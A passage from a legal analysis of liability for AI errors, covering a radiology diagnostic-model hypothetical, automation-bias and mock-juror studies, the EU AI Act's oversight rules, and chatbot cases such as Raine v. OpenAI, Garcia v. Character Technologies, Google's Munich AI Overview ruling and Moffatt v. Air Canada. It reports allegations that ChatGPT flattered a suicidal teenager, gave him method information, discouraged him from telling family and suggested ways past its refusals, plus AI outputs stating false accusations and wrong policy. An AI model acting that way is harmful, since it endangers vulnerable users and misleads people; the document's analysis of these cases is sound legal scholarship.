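If the radiologist was negligent, the Trust has to pay as her employer, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. Nobody can be vicariously liable for the model, since it is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong.

The taskforce added another route to liability in its final version. Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, which means they stay responsible for a vulnerable person's care even when they hand the work to someone else. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), a girl suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent. Hospitals owe a similar duty to patients. The taskforce gave the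 example of a Trust that uses a developer's diagnostic tool. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has taken on. The Trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

This duty might not help this patient, even though it sounds like strict liability. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises Woodland as covering harm from the contractor's negligence. If the developer trained and tested the model carefully and disclosed its error rate, it was not negligent either. The Trust could also argue that it had bought a tool and delegated nothing. In Davie v New Merton Board Mills (1959), a chip flew off a badly made tool and injured a worker's eye. The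 House of Lords held that his employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that rule in 1969, but only for employees. A model that interprets scans is more like an outside doctor than a hand tool, so the taskforce is probably right about a defective model, but its example gives less guidance on an error within a disclosed rate.

A Trust that compensates a patient can claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer is also liable to the patient. Otherwise the Trust needs an indemnity in its purchase contract.

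### The claim against the developer

The taskforce thought the developer of a specialised tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, be hard for radiologists to detect and cause harm. That is hard for this patient to show because a radiologist could easily have detected the tumour. A more visible tumour strengthens his claim against the radiologist but weakens his claim against the developer.

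That division of responsibility makes sense if radiologists reliably catch visible errors, but not if a "clear" result makes them less likely to look. Since the developer knows that radiologists will read scans with the model's results in front of them, a court should consider how hard the error was to notice under those conditions.

The patient would also have to prove that the developer was careless. A court would examine the training data and the testing to decide this. Records of similar misses before release would be his best evidence. Mandagere notes that the claim may fail if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the failure. The taskforce also suggested that developers who issue safety updates are more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman found this surprising because it might discourage updates, but thought that developers would be more worried about being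 sued for leaving a known fault in place.

Under strict product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and the taskforce thought pure software was unlikely to count. So the same model might be a product if it came inside a scanner but not if the hospital used it over the internet. The Law Commission plans to review the Act, while the EU's new directive already covers software.

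Even a model inside a scanner would not be defective just because it missed a tumour. In Gee v DePuy (2018), the High Court held that a type of metal hip was not defective merely because it shed debris, since all such hips do. A developer could argue that every diagnostic test misses some disease and that the developer had disclosed how often its model did. The patient would reply that people are entitled to expect a cancer detector to find an obvious cancer, whatever its average accuracy.

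### Proving that the delay mattered

The patient must also prove that prompt treatment would probably have led to a better outcome. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump under a patient's arm, and the delay in treatment cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost the case because he would probably have died within ten years even with prompt treatment. English courts award damages for a lost chance when a lawyer's negligence ends a lawsuit, but not when a doctor's negligence makes recovery less likely.

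The taskforce saw no reason why the principle of material contribution should not apply to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the principle covers cases in which several parties broke their duties and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The taskforce's example is two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold.

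The patient with the lung tumour would not need to rely on material contribution. A careful reading of the scan would have revealed the tumour whatever the model reported, so the radiologist's mistake made the difference by itself. She would almost certainly have looked again if the model had flagged the tumour, so any negligence by the developer also made the difference. Material contribution would help if two hospitals had each overlooked the tumour and neither delay alone was long enough to let it spread.

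Getting evidence may be a bigger problem. The patient needs to know which version of the model analysed his scan and what it reported. If the Trust or the developer failed to keep records it should have kept, a court may treat the patient's evidence more generously. But the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned that claimants may have too little evidence even to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

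### When nobody was careless

Now suppose that hospitals generally let the model clear scans, and radiologists read only the suspicious ones. The model clears the man's scan, so nobody reads it. The radiologist did nothing wrong, and the Trust followed a practice that a responsible body of experts supports. The developer tested the model properly and disclosed its error rate, and the software is not a product under English product liability law, so the patient gets no compensation. Clyde & Co expects defendants to make this argument whenever a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong result. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, also sees a gap in that law, according to Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*.

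In the taskforce's defence, patients have always gone uncompensated for some losses like this, such as when a careful radiologist overlooks a faint tumour. But this tumour was obvious. Before the hospital adopted the model, a radiologist would have read the scan, and missing the tumour would have been negligent. Now that the hospital lets the model read it instead, the same miss is no longer negligent. The gap in compensation is small while courts regard unsupervised use of AI as negligent, but it will grow if models become good enough for responsible professionals to stop checking them.

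Widen and Koopman's proposal for a "computer driver" suggests a way to close this gap. A court could compare the model's reading with what a competent radiologist would have reported and hold the Trust liable if the model fell short. The patient with the obvious tumour would win and the one with the faint tumour would lose, as they would have before.

### The learned intermediary in American law

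In the United States, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary", someone who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. A developer that told radiologists about the model's error rate and known blind spots would probably have met that duty, and the patient would have to rely mainly on a malpractice claim against the radiologist. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) similarly says that doctors carry most of the liability for negligence, while vendors' exposure remains limited.

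The doctrine protects a developer only if its warning was adequate. In Hollis v Dow Corning (1995), a Canadian case that the taskforce cited, the maker of a breast implant was liable because it had not properly warned surgeons that the implant could rupture. The doctrine is also no defence to a claim of design defect. An American patient could argue that a separate check for large tumours was feasible and would have caught his. Federal law blocks many such claims against devices that have gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, but far fewer against devices that have gone through a lighter process, as most AI imaging tools have.

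The doctrine suits drugs better than diagnostic models. If a doctor is warned that a drug is dangerous for people with weak kidneys, she can test the patient's kidneys. A radiologist who is warned that 2% of a model's results are wrong cannot tell which ones, so she can act on the warning only by reading every scan carefully herself.

### How mock jurors judge the doctor

American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, and several research teams have tested how AI affects that decision. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions with no AI, AI that found the problem,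 or AI that missed it, and told some of them how often the AI was wrong. These were the results for the brain bleed.

| What the participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and they learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

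A radiologist who followed a wrong model therefore fared slightly better than one who had used no model, and much better than one who overrode a correct model, even though she made the same mistake each time. The participants had some reason to judge the override more harshly, because a correct detection is some evidence that the bleed was visible. But that evidence is weak if the model also raises many false alarms.

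Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. In a follow-up by the same group, 282 people judged a radiologist who overrode an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When she made the same error after reading the scan first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*).

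Earlier work concerned treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, told 2,000 American adults about a cancer patient whose doctor received a model's advice to give either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table shows the average ratings when the model recommended the standard dose.

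| Participants | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 0.51 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 0.72 |

Doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the model's advice to give an unusual dose. The penalty for rejecting advice to give the standard dose was less than half as large among Americans, though the two samples may have differed in other ways. Doctors who rejected the standard dose also departed from normal care, so the penalty was not only for rejecting the model's advice.

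All these participants read short written cases and did not hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are poor predictions of real verdicts. The comparisons between versions of a case are more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random.

### Automation bias at the scanner

If overriding a model is legally dangerous, radiologists have a reason to follow it even when they have doubts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI gave a false alarm on half the scans. On those scans, the least experienced readers were certain that the flagged spot was normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both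 times. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences.

The invented case involves the opposite error, a false all-clear. Many of Kim's readers assumed that the software had been tuned to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists rating mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and errors were far more frequent than the 2% in the example, so a hospital should not expect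 these exact figures.

AI can still be worth using despite this bias. In Kim's study, readers found 97% of the aneurysms with AI and 88% without it. In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the average gain would be

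0.98 × 13.4 − 0.02 × 4.8 ≈ 13 points

so most patients would be better off. The patient whose obvious tumour went unreported is one of the few who would not.

### What review does to 200 errors

The value of human review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the radiologist catches 80% of the model's 200 wrong results, she lets through

200 × 0.20 = 40

If automation bias cuts her catch rate to 40%, she lets through

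200 × 0.60 = 120

In both cases the hospital has the same model, radiologist and written policy of human review, but three times as many errors reach patients in the second.

She will also sometimes change a correct result. Suppose she wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct ones.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors she lets through | 40 | 120 |
| Correct results she changes | 98 | 98 |
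| Total errors | 138 | 218 |

Without any review there would be 200 errors, so the less attentive reviewer makes the total worse. Review reduces the number of errors only when

c × E > f × (N − E)

where c is the share of errors she catches, E the number of errors, f the share of correct results she wrongly changes and N the number of scans. This counts every error equally, which is too simple. If she mostly catches missed cancers and mostly adds unnecessary follow-up scans, even the less attentive review may be worthwhile.

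A hospital can measure c by slipping scans that show known tumours, but carry a false "clear" result, into the radiologist's normal work, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. With 50 such scans, a radiologist with a catch rate of 80% would find about 40 of the tumours, and one with a catch rate of 40% would find about 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

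One way to raise the catch rate may be to have her read each scan before she sees the model's result. Kim's readers took an average of 179.4 seconds per scan without AI and 136.0 with it. If the hospital kept the AI-assisted reading and added an unaided one, 10,000 scans would take about

10,000 × 179.4 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 498 extra hours

If that raised her catch rate from 40% to 80%, she would catch 80 more errors, with about six hours of work for each. Second looks should be quicker than full readings, so the actual time is probably shorter. The mock-juror study showed that reading twice reduces blame, but it did not show that it catches more disease, so a hospital would have to test whether her catch rate improves.

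### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk because an independent body has to assess it as a medical device. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore a result, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The Act also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

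Article 14 does not yet bind the developer in the example. Under the Act as passed, it would have applied to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028. It will then cover tools sold in the EU, including those of British developers, but not a tool used only in an English hospital.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of the system's errors that human overseers must catch. The radiologist in the example could have overridden the model and may have known all about automation bias, but awareness alone may do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. If a developer had to show how well radiologists catch the system's errors in realistic conditions, it would have stronger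 evidence that its design works. The Act gives an injured patient no claim for damages, but a breach of Article 14 could help him under the EU's product liability directive, which presumes a defect when a product does not meet a relevant mandatory safety requirement.

### Blame for a system the doctor cannot check

Critics object that human oversight can leave a doctor to take the blame for a system she has no real way to check. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the impact of the system's failure. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the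 fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the scenarios involved radiology, where the doctor would be the user.

The objection is weaker for the man with the obvious tumour, because the radiologist had the scan and the training to read it. It is much stronger when a model produces a risk score from patterns that no human can see. She can override such a score but has no independent basis for deciding when to, so a court should instead look at whether the Trust and the developer tested the system properly.

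Making doctors fully responsible may not make them more careful either. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly divided 96 physicians into four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from an AI model and could then change the diagnosis. Those who had learned that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Those who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI were right 71.7% of the time. With only 24 physicians in each group, the result needs repeating. Such a reminder would not have helped the man with the tumour, because the radiologist and the model agreed. It could have helped only if she had found the tumour and recorded her reading before seeing the model's.

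Letting the Trust pay answers part of the objection. The NHS normally covers damages for its employed doctors' negligence, so the radiologist would not have to pay them herself, though she could still face a disciplinary investigation. The court should also look at how much time the Trust gave her. If it allowed one minute per scan because the model was supposed to save time, the Trust itself was careless in how it organised the work, and the patient could sue it for that without blaming her.

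## Chatbots that cause harm while working as built

A chatbot's replies go straight to the user, without a professional checking them first as a radiologist checks a diagnostic model's output. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found months of conversations about suicide on his devices. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

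### What the Raines say OpenAI built

*Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it affirmed Adam Raine's most self-destructive thoughts. No court has yet tested this account. His parents blame several features of GPT-4o, the model he used. Its memory, on by default, saved personal details and reused them in later conversations. Its replies used the language of friendship and empathy, flattered him, and often ended with an offer to keep talking. By March 2025 he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT.

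The Raines also criticise the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. They say it required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to assume that users meant well and not to ask what they intended. A model that never asks will often fail to recognise a request it should refuse. The Raines allege that OpenAI left this conflict in place because it had cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google presented a rival.

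OpenAI's moderation software scored every message for signs of self-harm. The Raines say it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. Nothing ended the conversations or alerted a person. The software scored the last photograph he sent at 0%, so a filter that judged each message separately would have failed on the final night.

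Part of their evidence about flattery is OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew within days. The admission suggests that OpenAI could adjust how much the model flattered people, but it does not establish how much the model flattered Adam.

A competent counsellor who read what Adam typed would have asked him directly about suicide, kept talking to him and brought in his parents or a doctor. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how unwell he was.

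### Why the injured side says the system worked

Here the injured side argues that the chatbot did what it was built to do, which was the defendants' argument in the trading and driving cases. OpenAI's first public response came closer to describing a breakdown. It said that it trained ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines, but that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

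The Raines have several reasons to argue that ChatGPT worked as intended. If it malfunctioned, OpenAI can describe Adam's death as a rare failure of a system meant to protect him. A dangerous design would put every user at risk and give a court grounds to order changes as well as damages. California also allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which can include a conscious disregard for safety, and a deliberate choice fits that description much better than a bug does. The Raines can also try to avoid the rules that protect people who publish words by attacking the design.

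The First Amended Complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in October 2025, alleged that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on suicide before the plaintiffs' son, Adam Raine, died.

This strategy has a drawback, because OpenAI can also use the Model Spec in its defense. If the spec required the model to refuse self-harm requests, then a reply that answered one departed from OpenAI's written intention. The Raines can respond that the real design is what OpenAI trained and released, and that a company which rewards long, agreeable conversations cannot rely on a rule its model often breaks. They have some evidence that the model's behavior differed from the rule. OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time, and the model scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm. When OpenAI retested it in August 2025 with conversations of several turns, the score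 fell to 73.5%.

Those tests are an example of verification without validation, because OpenAI checked the model against single questions although it had built a product for long conversations.

### OpenAI's answer

In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed the death at least partly on his misuse of the chatbot. The company's terms of use required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent, banned using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or trying to get around its safeguards, and told users not to treat its output as their only source of information. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

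The misuse argument is hard to sustain if OpenAI could foresee the use. The Raines quote Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". They allege that its memory had recorded Adam's age and that ChatGPT itself suggested to him how to get past its refusals. OpenAI would also have difficulty relying on its terms of use, because Californian law generally lets minors cancel their contracts and American product law seldom lets a seller use contract terms to escape liability for physical injury.

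The 100 referrals help both sides. They show that a safeguard operated, but also that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

OpenAI's better defence is causation. The Raines must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the death of a boy who, by his own account in the chats, had been suicidal since he was about 11. Nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But an endlessly affirming chatbot is most likely to harm people who are already at risk, and OpenAI could expect many such users.

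OpenAI could also cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988) to argue that it had no duty to prevent Adam's suicide. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. But Nally concerned a failure to prevent a death, whereas the Raines accuse OpenAI of making Adam's death more likely. The ordinary duty not to create a danger covers that accusation.

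Pretrial proceedings have moved slowly, and Raine had not reached trial by early December 2026. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Raine with similar suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 suits in all, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

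### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts generally do not treat ideas as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for what the book said. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might resemble a chart. That comparison does not fit the Raines' case well, because they argue that ChatGPT produced the intended result.

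The fullest ruling on chatbots so far comes from Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

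Conway drew on a Florida case in which a driver for the ride service Lyft, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit a man. The injured man could sue over the app as a product because his complaint was not about any idea it conveyed. Similarly, a court can decide whether Character.AI should have had an age check without reading any messages.

Flattery is harder to classify. OpenAI can increase or reduce it through training, which makes it look like a design choice, but a reply is flattering only because of what its words mean. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. That reasoning is too broad, since a harmful book is also possible only because somebody printed it. Garcia therefore helps the Raines most on age checks, parental alerts and the handling of flagged messages, and least on the affirming tone that is central to their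 story.

Conway also allowed the claims against Google to continue. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology and computing power, and that Google's own researchers had warned of the risks. If a court accepted these allegations at trial, a supplier could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. As a trial judge's decision, it does not bind Californian courts.

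The Raines also have a negligence claim, which does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, because negligence covers services as well. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists negligence and wrongful death alongside strict liability among the familiar doctrines that plaintiffs are applying to chatbots. If ChatGPT is a product, though, the defendant's task is harder in California, because once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

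### Whether its output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits American courts' power to award damages for speech. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. Character Technologies argued that its users had the same right to receive a chatbot's words as to hear a song or play a video game.

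Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had listed media that courts protect without explaining how words assembled by a language model resembled them. Video games, for example, count as speech because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model make a decision.

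Critics thought Conway had dismissed the issue too quickly. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis "cursory", and the American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) also objected to it. They have a serious point, because if a chatbot's answers had no free-speech protection, a state could punish a company for answers that criticised the state's governor. Readers' interest in such answers does not depend on whether a human wrote them.

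A court could protect those answers without protecting everything a chatbot produces. Osbourne sang the same words to every listener and knew nothing about any of them, whereas ChatGPT composed each reply for one boy, using what he had told it about himself. A person who privately encouraged a particular teenager to kill himself could hardly use McCollum as a defense. A court could therefore accept that chatbot output is usually speech and still let a claim like the Raines' go to a jury.

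The next ruling may come in a different kind of case, a widow's suit against OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has asked the court to reject the free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

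### What a safer chatbot would do

The Raines propose that ChatGPT should automatically end conversations about suicide. They point out that it already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics. This shows that OpenAI can make a model refuse a type of request, but cutting off a suicidal person who confides in a chatbot could carry a risk of harm that refusing to reproduce a novel does not. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations but instructed them not to use it if the user might be at immediate risk of self-harm.

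A better design would have the chatbot refuse to give information about suicide methods, keep talking, and try to connect the user with a person. Refusing would do little harm beyond some frustration for novelists and researchers. Modest evidence suggests that connecting users with a person helps. In a 2007 study of suicidal callers to American crisis lines, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that hopelessness and the intent to die fell during the call, though the study had no comparison group. Showing someone a phone number also falls well short of getting them to call it, and ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that Adam call a crisis line.

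In October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The test measured how well replies matched the clinicians' guidance, and nobody has measured whether fewer people died.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, so human review is expensive. Suppose that software flagging users after one worrying message catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while a stricter version that waits for repeated signs catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%. Suppose also that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged user and works 40 hours a week.

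| | One worrying message | Repeated signs |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the software flags | 1,080,000 | 840,000 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Other people it flags | 7,988,000 | 399,400 |
| Share of flagged people who are at risk | 12% | 68% |
| Reviewers needed | 37,800 | 5,200 |

The error rates are invented, but the pattern would hold for any rare danger. That pattern suggests using the loose rule for low-stakes responses, such as showing a crisis line, and the strict rule before a stranger reads somebody's private messages or calls their parents. Adam would have met almost any strict rule, because 23 of his messages scored above 90% confidence and his numbers rose for months. His case is therefore good evidence that some form of escalation was feasible for him, though it doesn't show how hard detection is in general.

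Limiting flattery also makes a chatbot less appealing to users. In experiments in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model that August, so many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. A jury weighing risks against benefits would have to decide whether users' enjoyment of flattery counts as a benefit. It surely does for most adults, but for a teenager in crisis it is the source of the danger. This favours treating minors differently over making every chatbot colder.

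Companies have since added safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents about possible self-harm. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. This restriction does not depend on detecting which users are at risk, but it also shuts out teenagers who used the app harmlessly. California now requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Changes made after Adam's death do not prove that OpenAI was negligent before it, but they make it harder to argue that such safeguards were impossible.

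### Google's false answer about two publishers

A false statement can do damage without a long conversation. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's model writes from web pages, appeared above the links. It said the company was known for dubious practices, tied it to unrelated businesses, and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

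The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that the email address they had used could not handle complaints and sent them to an online form. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted the publishers most of the injunction they wanted against Google, which faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of it. The court held Google directly responsible because the AI-generated overview was Google's own statement. German law lets a search engine wait for a complaint about an obvious violation before it must act on a link, because it cannot check the whole web and does not write the pages. But Google's model had combined pages into claims that none of them made. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never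 accused them of anything.

Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

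The German court also gave the overview weaker protection as free expression, because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. This resembles Barrett's doubt in the United States, but the court only gave the interest in free expression less weight and did not exclude it.

The court could order Google to stop without finding it at fault, and it awarded no damages. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google had announced an appeal. According to Security Management, Google told journalists that overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web".

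Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand that the summaries draw on other people's pages, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two results can coexist because the trademark claim depended on whether Google was advertising something of its own, while the publishers' claim depended on who had accused them. But the courts disagree about what ordinary users think these summaries are. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that liability for every summary could lead companies to suppress too much.

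The Munich judges answered that worry by pointing out that Google could compare an overview with the pages it cites. An editor would have opened the law firm's article and seen that it concerned somebody else. A program could do part of this check by blocking any accusation against a company that the cited page does not name. That would have caught the worst error in this case, though it would not catch every error.

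### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. A competent agent would have known the policy or looked it up. Air Canada refused to pay and offered him a C$200 coupon.

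In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care to keep its information accurate, and had failed to do so. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

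Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so nobody knows whether it malfunctioned or answered as programmed, but this made no difference to Moffatt's claim. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. A clear disclaimer might have helped the airline. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), the English case that established liability for careless statements, a bank avoided liability because it had given its credit reference "without responsibility". Air Canada could have checked that the chatbot stated the rule accurately by testing its answers against the fare policy whenever the chatbot or the policy changed.

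### When a warning should be enough

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen the warnings repeatedly, doubted the answer and never published it, and Walters had suffered no financial loss. In the Munich case, anyone searching for the publisher could see the accusation, and the overview itself carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

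The best argument for honouring warnings starts from who knows what. A company may know how often its chatbot is wrong, but only the user knows how much depends on the answer. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

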